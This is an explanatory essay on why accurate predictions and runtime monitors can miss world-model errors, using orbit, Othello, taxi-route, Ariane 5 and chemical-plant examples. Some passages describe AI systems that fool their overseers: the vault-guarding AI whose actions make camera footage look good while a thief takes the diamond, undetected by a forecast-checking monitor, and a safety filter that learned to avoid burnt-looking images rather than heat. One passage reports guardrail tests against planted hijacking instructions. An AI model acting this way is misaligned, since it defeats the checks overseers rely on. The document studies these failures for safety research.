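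The positions came from a simulation of Newton's laws, but the training data did not include forces. The team gave the model some examples of the true forces and trained it further to predict the rest. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. On one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all of them nonsense. The model's accurate orbits were therefore a bad reason to trust it about forces.

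Part of the task may have been impossible for the same reason as with the pipe. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a light planet follows almost the same orbit as a heavy one. A planet's positions then carry almost no information about its mass, even though the force on it is proportional to its mass. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law received the true state, including the masses. The missing information about mass may account for some of the errors, but it doesn't obviously explain a law of gravity that leaves out distance.

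In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which started out random. The codes for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than the codes for distant ones, and training only roughly captured which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover the coordinates from the trained codes, and the R² was only about 0.86. Such a poor representation of position makes it hard for the model to work out distances, and harder still to work out forces.

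Liu and colleagues instead gave their models the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, its internal state encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). They call the first model Keplerian, after the astronomer who described the planets' elliptical orbits, and the second Newtonian, after the physicist who explained them.

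The reply shows that a transformer can represent forces, so the failure Vafa and colleagues found is not inevitable. But it doesn't make accurate predictions better evidence of a correct model. The Keplerian model made better long-range forecasts than the Newtonian one, so a monitor that scored forecasts would have ranked it higher. The test was easier than the original because every orbit had the same central mass and the force per unit of mass depended only on distance. The researchers found the forces inside the network by looking for them, which an engineer can do only after thinking of the right hidden quantity.

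The other experiments by Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Models trained on lists of moves usually predicted a legal next move. When the team trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. The models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

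This is an example of *state aliasing*, which occurs when a model's internal state fails to distinguish situations that differ. *Towards Safe World Models* gives three possible causes: the observations may be insufficient, the model may compress away an important feature, or it may fail to combine its observations over time. The first cause explains the camera-only robot's error but can't explain the Othello models' errors, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Fixing those errors requires a better model, since a new sensor would add no information. Whatever its cause, aliasing is dangerous when the merged situations call for different actions.

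### The diamond and the camera

Optimisation can push a system towards failures that its sensors miss. Kim and colleagues also simulated a vehicle that starts in a hot region and must leave before it overheats. Colour images show any burning only after the vehicle has left. Training on both colour and infrared images produced a safety filter that drove the vehicle out in time. Training on colour images alone produced a filter that stopped the vehicle inside the hot region, because staying there was the best way to avoid images of a burnt vehicle. The vehicle overheated without ever looking burnt in those images.

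In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe how this problem could arise in a much more capable system. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a human. Suppose one such sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts that the video will show a diamond, so a runtime monitor that compares the forecast with the recording finds no error, even though the diamond is gone.

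A search for actions that produce good-looking video favours failures the camera doesn't show, whereas a pipe is no more likely to rust where nobody is looking. The search will select a sequence that makes the video look good without protecting the diamond whenever that scores better than protecting it, and a better search is more likely to find such a sequence.

This case is more hopeful than the pipe case in one way, because the predictor may contain the information that the diamond is gone. It may have to represent the thief and the photograph to forecast the video correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train a "reporter", an extra component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

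The trainers can check the reporter's answers only in cases where they know the truth. One possible reporter translates what the predictor represents. Another works out what a human would believe after watching the video. Both give correct answers whenever the humans are right, so both do equally well in training. They differ only when the video misleads the humans, and the trainers have no reliable answers for those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training methods and described how each might still produce the wrong reporter.

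Eliciting latent knowledge can only help if the model has the relevant knowledge. The temperature record contains nothing about the pipe's wall, so even an honest reporter could not extract information about the wall from a model trained on that record. The colour images of the wax contain a little information about its temperature. In the vault example, the method can only reveal the theft if the predictor has some evidence of it, perhaps from earlier frames or from the planned actions.

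### How far the evidence on deployed systems goes

The experiments with the robot arm show that a hidden variable can defeat a learned safety filter on real hardware, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. The researchers chose the wax and the opaque bottle because these hide the relevant quantity, and they say such gaps are harder to identify in more complex settings. The studies of orbits and Othello did not measure safety outcomes.

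*Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey that cites 163 works, finds that several studies show missing state information affecting a model's predictions or an agent's behaviour in test environments, but far fewer trace an error from the internal state through the chosen plan to a physical consequence. The survey describes its own accounts of such chains as "causal possibilities, not accident reconstructions." It also finds that studies of real systems often lack the intermediate records needed to tell a world-model error from a bad specification or a late control signal.

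One result that the survey classes as operational comes from an experiment in which a world model's prediction errors revealed unexpected forces on a flying quadcopter. Those forces changed the readings, so a monitor could detect them. Evidence of errors that leave the readings unchanged is much harder to collect. If a plant logs only temperatures, an investigator has to cut open a burst pipe to find out that it burst because its wall was thin. We should therefore expect few recorded cases whether such failures are common or rare.

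## What does a good record show about states never visited?

Suppose the plant's operators have kept the coolant between 280 and 310 degrees for twenty years. In the engineers' world model, emergency cooling can bring the temperature back down from anything up to 350 degrees. In reality, the coolant starts to boil at 330, the bubbles stop it from carrying heat away, and the temperature climbs out of control. Unlike the thinning pipe example, this one involves no hidden variable, since the existing thermometer would show the problem immediately if the coolant ever got that hot.

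### Changing the model where the system never goes

Take a world model M with finitely many states and a policy π. Make a second model M′ by changing what happens next, in any way at all, but only at states that the system has probability zero of reaching under M when it follows π during the recording period. M and M′ are then observationally equivalent for π and that period, whatever the sensors. The proof takes two lines:

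1. Any path through the states that has positive probability under M stays where M and M′ agree, so it has the same probability under M′.
2. The probabilities of these paths add up to 1, so M′ has none left for any other path, and every record has the same probability under both models.

The result covers sensors that record everything, so adding more doesn't help. In its approximate version, if the system has probability η of reaching a changed state during the period, the total variation distance δ between the two models is at most η, because their records can't differ until the system reaches such a state. In the example of the seized backup pump, the main pump stops with probability 0.01 a year, and δ was 0.00999, which is within the bound.

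In M′, the coolant may boil at 330 degrees, at 315 or never, and the twenty years of readings fit all of these equally well. An engineer who knows the coolant's boiling point can rule most of them out, but she does so using chemistry rather than the plant's record.

### Can a state with probability zero matter?

A state the system never reaches can't cause harm if the specification concerns only what happens under π during the recording period.

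Safety proofs usually cover more than the states a system has already visited. The plant's proof may cover disturbances, such as a power cut that lets the coolant reach 335 degrees, but twenty years without a power cut provide no readings at that temperature. The owners may also adopt a new policy of running the coolant at 325 degrees to generate more electricity, which brings the plant within five degrees of boiling.

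The fallback is meant to take over in conditions that the ordinary policy avoids, so records of ordinary operation contain few or no examples of it working in those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a separately verified fallback, but that verification has to rest on a model of states that the plant may never have entered.

The claim that a state is unreachable may also come from the model itself. Suppose the coolant can't pass 310 degrees in the engineers' model because they left out two control valves sticking at the same time. If that hasn't happened in twenty years, its yearly probability could still be as high as about 0.14, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The specification allows an accident probability of 0.0001. So the record can't establish that states above 310 degrees are nearly as unlikely as the proof needs them to be, yet the proof leaves them unexamined because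 the model treats them as unreachable.

### How safety filters reduce their own evidence

A safety filter takes over when the system is about to leave the safe set, the states from which the fallback can still prevent a violation. To place the boundary of that set correctly, the filter needs a model that is accurate near the boundary. But a working filter takes over before the system gets there, so the model gets the least data where the filter depends on it most.

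Suppose the plant's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 295 degrees and a standard deviation of 3. In twenty years of hourly readings, about 240 will be above 304 degrees, five or six above 307, and probably none above 310. The filter switches to emergency cooling at 340 because the engineers' model puts the boundary of the safe set at 350. The real boundary is at 330, so the filter would act too late. The 175,200 readings give no evidence of this error because they are all far below 330.

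Retraining the model on the plant's own data wouldn't help much. Readings above 307 degrees make up about 0.003 per cent of the total, so a model could be badly wrong about all of them and still have a very low average error.

Each time a filter intervenes, it provides some evidence about how the fallback performs from the state where the fallback took over. If a clumsy controller triggers the filter every week, the engineers will soon have a good idea of how the fallback performs from the intervention threshold. If they then improve the controller, the interventions stop and the engineers get no more of this evidence. If the threshold is too cautious, the interventions show that the fallback works from there, but not how much further the system could safely have gone.

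This argument is based on how filters work, and we can't use it to estimate how large the resulting errors are. Their size depends on how well the model carries over from ordinary states to the boundary. Equations that engineers have tested on many similar plants may carry over well, but a neural network trained only on this plant's readings is based on much less evidence.

### Ariane 5

Engineers also take a model into unvisited states when they move a trusted component to a new machine. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4, the rocket's predecessor.

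The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch. It had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The designers of earlier Ariane rockets had set it up this way so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it to match the earlier rockets' software.

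While it ran, the function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the number could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Less than 37 seconds into the sequence, the number passed the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, with identical software, did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

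A model in which the software tolerates any horizontal velocity predicts the same record for every Ariane 4 flight as a model in which the software shuts down above the limit. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would therefore not have helped anyone choose between the two models.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which amounted to claiming that the dangerous states were unreachable. They also wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

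The software detected the error when it happened and shut the unit down so that the other one could take over. That makes sense when a random hardware fault has hit one unit, but here both units shared the same design error. In the Board's view, the project had wrongly assumed that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault".

Ariane 5 is an easier case than the boiling coolant because the engineers could have found the fault before launch. They had predictions of the new trajectory, and the Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure. The project ran many simulations of the whole flight, but these used a software model instead of the real inertial units.

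### Bursting in adaptive control

An adaptive controller keeps re-estimating its model of the system from recent data and adjusts its behaviour to match. If the system stays in one narrow condition, the estimates can drift far from the true values without any prediction going wrong.

Suppose a heater with power u produces a temperature of g × u + d, where g is the effect of each unit of power and d is the temperature without heating. The true values are g = 2 and d = 0. The controller holds u at 10, which gives the target of 20 degrees. Estimates of g = 1.5 and d = 5 also predict 20 degrees, as do g = 1.1 and d = 9. At constant power, the readings determine only the sum 10g + d, so small disturbances can push the two estimates in opposite directions without the readings correcting them.

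The drift eventually affects the controller's corrections. When the temperature is off target by e degrees, the controller changes the power by −e/ĝ, where ĝ is its estimate of g. This actually changes the temperature by −2e/ĝ, so the next error is e × (1 − 2/ĝ). With ĝ = 1.5, each error is a third the size of the one before, with the opposite sign. With ĝ = 1.1, it is 82 per cent of the size, and with ĝ = 0.9, it is 122 per cent. Once ĝ falls below 1, even a small disturbance grows into large swings. These vary the power enough for the controller to estimate g accurately again, so the temperature settles and the drift can start again.

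Control engineers call this *bursting*. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used estimation algorithms can produce it. "Persistency of excitation" means that the inputs keep varying enough to determine every parameter. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson suggested that a lack of it causes bursting when there are random disturbances. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a related slow instability that appears as a drift. They noted that it doesn't occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

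Monitoring the predictions would give little warning in the heater example, because they stay accurate throughout the drift and become inaccurate only when the burst begins. The controller is also changing its policy using a model it fitted under the old policy. One of the field's lessons, according to Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), is that a model estimated from a system's data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so an adaptive algorithm may recommend a change of controller that makes the system unstable. Engineers can counter the drift by deliberately varying the inputs, but this somewhat reduces the steadiness that the controller was there to provide.

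### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For learned models, researchers can directly measure the difference between ordinary and unusual states. In the 2024 study with the disc-dropping game, Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on taxi routes, using real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them.

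The team built three sets of routes, containing 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths and 91 million random walks. The noisy paths were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the streets' lengths to imitate traffic. They trained a separate model on each set and tested it on pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in its training data.

On ordinary routes, the top predicted next move of all three models was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97 per cent of cases.

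The researchers then tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn without one. The map for the random-walk model still contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. A few random errors would not have produced these, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

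They also tested detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a different legal move that still left a valid route to the destination. A "random" detour was any such move, and an "adversarial" detour was the one the model ranked lowest. The table gives the fraction of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
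| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

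The shortest-path routes in the training data average about 40 moves, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of routes would meet at least one. In the 1 per cent column, the fraction of valid routes fell by 0.30, so most of the routes that met a detour must have failed.

The construction with M and M′ explains why the training data mattered so much. Shortest paths never include a wrong turn, so a detour usually puts a model trained on them in a situation that had probability zero in training, and the training data didn't determine what it should predict there. A random walk can take almost any legal turn, so most detours put the random-walk model in situations that could have occurred in training. That model still performed well when one move in ten was a detour.

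Longer training helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same random walks for six passes through the data, instead of the original study's one. With random detours at 75 per cent of moves, 85 per cent of routes remained valid for a model with the standard training objective, and 95 per cent for two models with other objectives. All of these models scored 100 per cent on ordinary next moves, so the next-move test could not have revealed the difference.

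### The map inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal workings of the random-walk model and found that it had not learned a garbled version of Manhattan, although that is the obvious reading of the reconstructed map.

Researchers could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy on held-out routes for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then edited the activity to move the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next move was right for the new position in more than half of the trials. So the model was using the encoded position to choose its moves, not just storing it. The evidence about streets is good but weaker. A linear probe identified where a legal move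 would lead in 89.2 per cent of cases.

The model produced impossible routes because its representations of intersections overlap. It represents about 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions. Usually the signal for the true intersection is still the strongest. When that signal weakens and noise increases, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations. The others add impossible streets to the reconstructed map.

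The failures were concentrated in conditions that were rare in training. The map test used starting points and destinations a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training routes, so many taxis were still far from their destinations late in the ride. Beckmann and colleagues looked at states in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.1 per cent of states on ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the map test, where they accounted for 57.4 per cent of the failures. In the map test, a failure was about 24 times as likely in one of these states as in any other.

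Detours had a similar effect. A single forced move disrupted the position signal no more than one of the model's own moves. But repeated adversarial detours pushed the taxi away from its destination until it was again many moves into a ride with many still to go. Under a slightly looser definition, at least 40 moves made and 20 to go, such states made up 0.4 per cent of ordinary rides and 32.3 per cent of rides with detours.

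To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened the signal for the true intersection after every move. In the map test, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With adversarial detours at 75 per cent of moves, the success rate rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Losing track of position is clearly part of the problem, but more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed.

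The reanalysis changes the diagnosis for the random-walk model. It had learned the map but sometimes failed to track its position, so the natural remedy is to train it on more long rides to distant destinations. The original diagnosis still looks about right for the other two models. The researchers could reliably read the current intersection from the shortest-path model for only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and from the noisy model for only 17.1 per cent.

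Accuracy on ordinary routes is not a reliable guide to how a model behaves off them. The next-move test gave all three models a score of 1.00 on ordinary routes. In the new tests with adversarial detours, the success rates were 0.0 per cent for the shortest-path model, 0.2 per cent for the noisy model and 63.1 per cent for the random-walk model.

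## What can be known about actions that were never taken?

Safety proofs often depend on actions that appear nowhere in a system's records, such as starting the backup pump or handing control to a fallback. An engineer may want to know the average effect of such an action (an interventional prediction) or what it would have done in one past case (an individual counterfactual). Experiments can provide the interventional prediction but usually not the counterfactual.

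Without an experiment, even a long log can be badly wrong about the average effects of actions that operators take every day if the operators knew something that isn't in the log.

### A hidden cause in the log

Suppose a chemical plant processes its raw material, or feed, in batches, and operators run each batch at a high or a low rate. The feed is contaminated in 20 per cent of batches. The operators can tell, perhaps from the smell, but the log records only the rate and whether the reactor overheated. They choose the high rate with probability 0.9 for clean feed and 0.1 for contaminated feed. At the high rate, a clean batch overheats with probability 0.01 and a contaminated one with probability 0.5. No batch overheats at the low rate. The table gives the average numbers per 1,000 batches.

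| | Clean feed | Contaminated feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All batches | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Batches the operators run at the high rate | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Of these, batches that overheat | 7.2 | 10 | 17.2 |
| Batches that would overheat if all ran at the high rate | 8 | 100 | 108 |

In the log, 17.2 of 740 high-rate batches overheat, or 2.3 per cent. If the owners impose the high rate on every batch, 10.8 per cent will overheat. Statisticians call this confounding: a hidden cause affects both the choice of action and the outcome. A log of a million batches would determine the 2.3 per cent figure to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the figure would still be wrong for the new policy.

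The log is misleading because skilled operators usually avoid the high rate when the feed is contaminated. It would show the true 10.8 per cent of high-rate batches overheating if they had ignored contamination when choosing the rate, but only 1 per cent if they had never run contaminated feed at the high rate.

A world model trained on this log predicts that 2.3 per cent of high-rate batches will overheat. This prediction is accurate as long as the operators stay in charge, so a runtime monitor has no error to detect. A world with no contamination, in which every high-rate batch has a 2.3 per cent chance of overheating, would produce the same log, so the two worlds are observationally equivalent under the operators' policy. But the risk of always using the high rate differs between them by a factor of more than four.

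From the log, the risk of imposing the high rate is between 1.7 and 27.7 per cent. Of all batches, 1.7 per cent ran at the high rate and overheated, and 26 per cent ran at the low rate. Anywhere from none to all of those low-rate batches might have overheated at the high rate. Narrowing this range using the log requires an added assumption.

Running the new policy would expose the error. Suppose an automatic controller runs every batch at the high rate, and a betting monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 happens to place the best possible bets. Each batch that overheats multiplies the monitor's wealth by about 4.6, and each batch that doesn't multiplies it by about 0.91. The alarm typically sounds after about 54 batches, of which about six have overheated. This delay may be acceptable if overheating only spoils the batch, but if overheating can cause an explosion, the first evidence against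 the world model may be an accident.

### Offline and online probabilities

Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, describe the general problem. A person who can see a latent variable produces a set of records, and an automatic controller that can't see it then has to act safely. They distinguish the "offline" probabilities in the person's records from the "online" probabilities that the controller will face. For a given visible state, these are:

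offline: P(next | u) = Σ P(w) × π(u | w) × P(next | u, w) ÷ Σ P(w) × π(u | w)

online: P(next | u) = Σ P(w) × P(next | u, w)

Here u is the action, "next" is the next visible state, and the sums run over the possible values w of the latent variable. The term π(u | w) is the probability that the person chose u when the latent variable was w. In the plant, w is the condition of the feed. The offline formula gives (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.023, and the online formula gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108.

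The formulas differ only in that the offline one weights each hidden condition by how often the person took the action in it. They agree if either the person's choice or the outcome doesn't depend on the hidden condition.

An action's recorded safety can differ greatly from its safety when a controller imposes it. In one of Jing and Nakahira's examples, the latent variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is always safe when the value is 0, but safe only 10 per cent of the time when it is 1. The person takes the action half the time when the value is 0 and never when it is 1. Every recorded use of the action was therefore safe, but a controller that imposed it would stay safe with probability only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

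They also simulated a car on a road whose slipperiness no sensor recorded. The human driver in the data could see the road and braked harder when it was slippery. The car had to obey a varying speed limit throughout a ten-step run with probability at least 0.8. A standard safety method used the offline probabilities to decide which accelerations were safe, with settings that guaranteed this 0.8 minimum if those probabilities were right. The controller satisfied the method's condition, but its probability of obeying the limit throughout the run was still below 0.8.

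A second controller, which used a certificate designed for latent variables, met the target. The simulation was small, and the team gave that controller an unbiased estimate of long-term risk. They also didn't test the standard method with the correct online probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure came from confounding rather than other differences between the two controllers. The simulation is still an example of a valid safety calculation failing because it used accurate records of someone else's driving.

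### When a log gives the right average

A log can omit a variable that affects outcomes without being misleading. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) study robot arms that push and grasp objects whose mass and friction no sensor measures. They prove that the logged effect of an action equals the effect of imposing it if, among other conditions, the log contains everything that influenced the choice of action. The hidden mass makes the outcome uncertain, but it biases the log only if unlogged information about it also influenced the choice.

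In the chemical plant, the log would give the right average if the operators had no sense of smell, or if an automatic controller had chosen the rates using only recorded readings and random numbers. This is a reason to prefer logs from such controllers to logs from skilled people, even if the people ran the plant better.

The proof also requires the records to include cases where the action was taken in each kind of situation of interest. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation provides no evidence about the alternatives there. This is the problem with the cooling plant's backup pump.

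An engineer can find a missing action by counting how often each action appears in the log. Confounding is harder to notice because the log may contain 740,000 examples of an action without recording what the operators could smell when they chose it. To find confounding, she has to ask how the operators made their decisions.

### When blocking an action changes what follows

Adding a safety measure can itself be an action that nobody has yet taken. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers AI agents that use tools to send emails, move money and edit files. A guardrail inspects each action the agent proposes and blocks it if it appears to break a rule. Ray proves that developers may not be able to predict how well the guardrail will work by applying it to a log of the agent running without one.

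The proof compares two agents that each make two proposals. Each agent's first proposal breaks a rule with some probability, say 0.1. If nothing blocks it, the second proposal is always harmless, so logs recorded without a guardrail look the same for both agents. But if a guardrail blocks the first proposal, agent A makes a harmless second proposal, while agent B tries to break a rule again with some probability, say 0.5.

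Suppose the guardrail's judge gives every proposal the same score, so the guardrail can't identify the ones that break a rule. To prevent every violation by agent A, it only has to block the first proposal, which stops 0.9 harmless proposals on average. With agent B, blocking only the first proposal would let a violation through half the time, so the guardrail has to block the second as well, which raises the average to 1.4. No method that uses only the ungated logs and the judge's scores can distinguish the two agents.

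This example involves no hidden cause. The logs are accurate, but they contain no blocked proposals, so they can't show how an agent responds to being blocked.

Ray also tested guardrails on a small language-model agent, using a benchmark with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. Over 949 episodes, a strict guardrail reduced the rate of successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 per cent and blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more lenient guardrail, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guardrail as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, but if the agent chooses its outputs at random, some of these attacks may reflect chance differences between runs.

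The same problem affects a runtime monitor that can switch a system to its fallback. Connecting the monitor to the controls gives the system a new policy, and earlier records don't show how the surroundings will respond when the monitor triggers the fallback.

### Self-confirming beliefs

A wrong belief about an action can last indefinitely if it is the reason nobody takes that action. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) describes this situation in game theory. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs about how the others will behave. Those beliefs must agree with everything the player sees during play, but they can be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. In a Nash equilibrium, players are also right about those responses.

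The idea also applies to a single decision-maker dealing with the physical world. Suppose an accident at the cooling plant would cost $100 million and a test start of the backup pump costs $10,000. Under Model A, the probability of an accident is 0.00001 a year, so accidents cost $1,000 a year on average. Even a perfect backup could save no more than that, so the owners reasonably decide against an annual test. In world B, where the backup has seized, accidents cost $1 million a year on average, and a single test and repair would prevent nearly all of that.

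The owners are making the best decision according to their model, and every reading agrees with the model. More careful optimisation wouldn't help, because it would use the same figure of 0.999 for the backup and reach the same decision. The error can last until the main pump fails or someone tests the backup for a reason outside the model, such as a legal requirement.

Some model errors are more likely to be corrected through use than others. If the model is too optimistic about an action, a controller that uses it will tend to take the action and expose the error, perhaps with serious consequences. If the model is too pessimistic, the controller will avoid the action and never produce evidence that it was safe, which mainly wastes opportunities. Optimism about a backup or a fallback is more dangerous, because it makes testing seem unnecessary and ordinary operation doesn't use the equipment.

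### What would have happened in one past case

As with the dry and greased seals, engineers who know the average effect of every action exactly may still be unable to say what a different action would have done in a particular case. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives another example. Let U be a hidden disturbance, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first action produces the outcome U. The second action produces U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. Both actions produce outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both worlds, so no experiment that tries one action at a time can distinguish the worlds. But if the first action has just produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other.

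Seeing the outcome of 0.9 doesn't help even someone who wants a cautious guess. To minimize the average squared error in the worse of the two worlds, they should guess 0.5 whatever they saw, the same guess they would have made before seeing anything.

The same thing happens with harm. Suppose each of two actions harms 30 per cent of cases. They may harm the same cases or entirely different ones:

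| Per 100 cases | Harmed by both actions | Harmed only by the first | Harmed only by the second | Harmed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Independent | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| No overlap | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The share of cases harmed only by the second action can be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. Yang and colleagues make the general point that records of what happened can determine the average effect of switching from one action to another, but not the probability that the switch causes harm.

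A more powerful world model might do better. A generative model produces each outcome by feeding random noise into a learned function. After seeing an outcome, the model can work out which noise would have produced it, then feed that noise into the function with a different action. This appears to hold the hidden conditions fixed.

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that training on records of what happened does not make this procedure reliable. For example, a model might generate the outcome U for both actions. Replacing U with 1 − U for the second action only leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. But if the first action gave 0.9, the model's counterfactual for the second action changes from 0.9 to 0.1. By the theorem, developers can relabel the noise separately for each action without changing any prediction that the data can test,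 so a larger model or more data of the same kind doesn't help.

The proof assumes that the records never contain two actions taken under the same disturbance. The result doesn't apply if a simulator can provide such pairs by replaying a situation exactly, or if the developers know the mechanism. The paper also recovers approximate counterfactuals over short times by assuming that actions and disturbances act as separate forces.

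Some self-driving researchers say their world models can answer counterfactual questions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that such models usually answer the question about averages instead. Suppose a recording shows a red car coming out of a side street, and an investigator asks what the camera would have recorded if the self-driving car had accelerated. The usual method is to give the model the new trajectory and the video from before the red car appeared. The model then generates a plausible future, which may not contain a red car.

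Zhang and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where they could replay the same traffic with a different action and record the true outcome. They tried the usual method with two world models, and it failed to match that outcome with either one. They then copied what the original recording showed into the new camera view and had the model fill in only the rest. This recovered much of what the usual method had lost.

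The improvement doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because it relied on the assumption that the other vehicles would follow fixed paths whatever the self-driving car did. Under that assumption, the red car would have emerged in either case. The test covered only a second or so after the change of action. Over a longer period, other drivers might have braked or swerved in response, and the recording wouldn't show how.

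### What "almost always" means

These examples are not rare. The causal hierarchy theorem, from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021), covers causal models in general. For a particular model, one of Pearl's levels "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. Data from the lower level would then be enough to answer every question at the higher level.

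According to the theorem, collapse almost never happens. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a formal version, in which the models for which it happens have Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume, so these models take up no volume in the space of all models.

In the simplified example of the two harmful actions, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second actions cause harm. The share of cases harmed only by the second action lies between the larger of 0 and p₂ − p₁ and the smaller of p₂ and 1 − p₁. These limits are equal only if one of the actions always or never causes harm. Those exceptions are the four edges of the square of possible values of p₁ and p₂, which have zero area.

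"Almost always" therefore describes the space of possible models, not how often the problem occurs in real systems. Engineers don't pick their systems at random from that space, and they may deliberately build one on or near an edge. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the disagreement is. If the first action causes harm in 0.1 per cent of cases and the second in 30 per cent, the share harmed only by the second is between 29.9 and 30 per cent, a range too narrow to affect most safety decisions.

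If the model can include hidden common causes, the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021) note in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that observational data alone can never determine a model in this wider class. In the chemical plant, the range for the risk of the high rate shrinks to a single number only if the operators run every batch at the high rate, and then the log contains nothing about the low rate.

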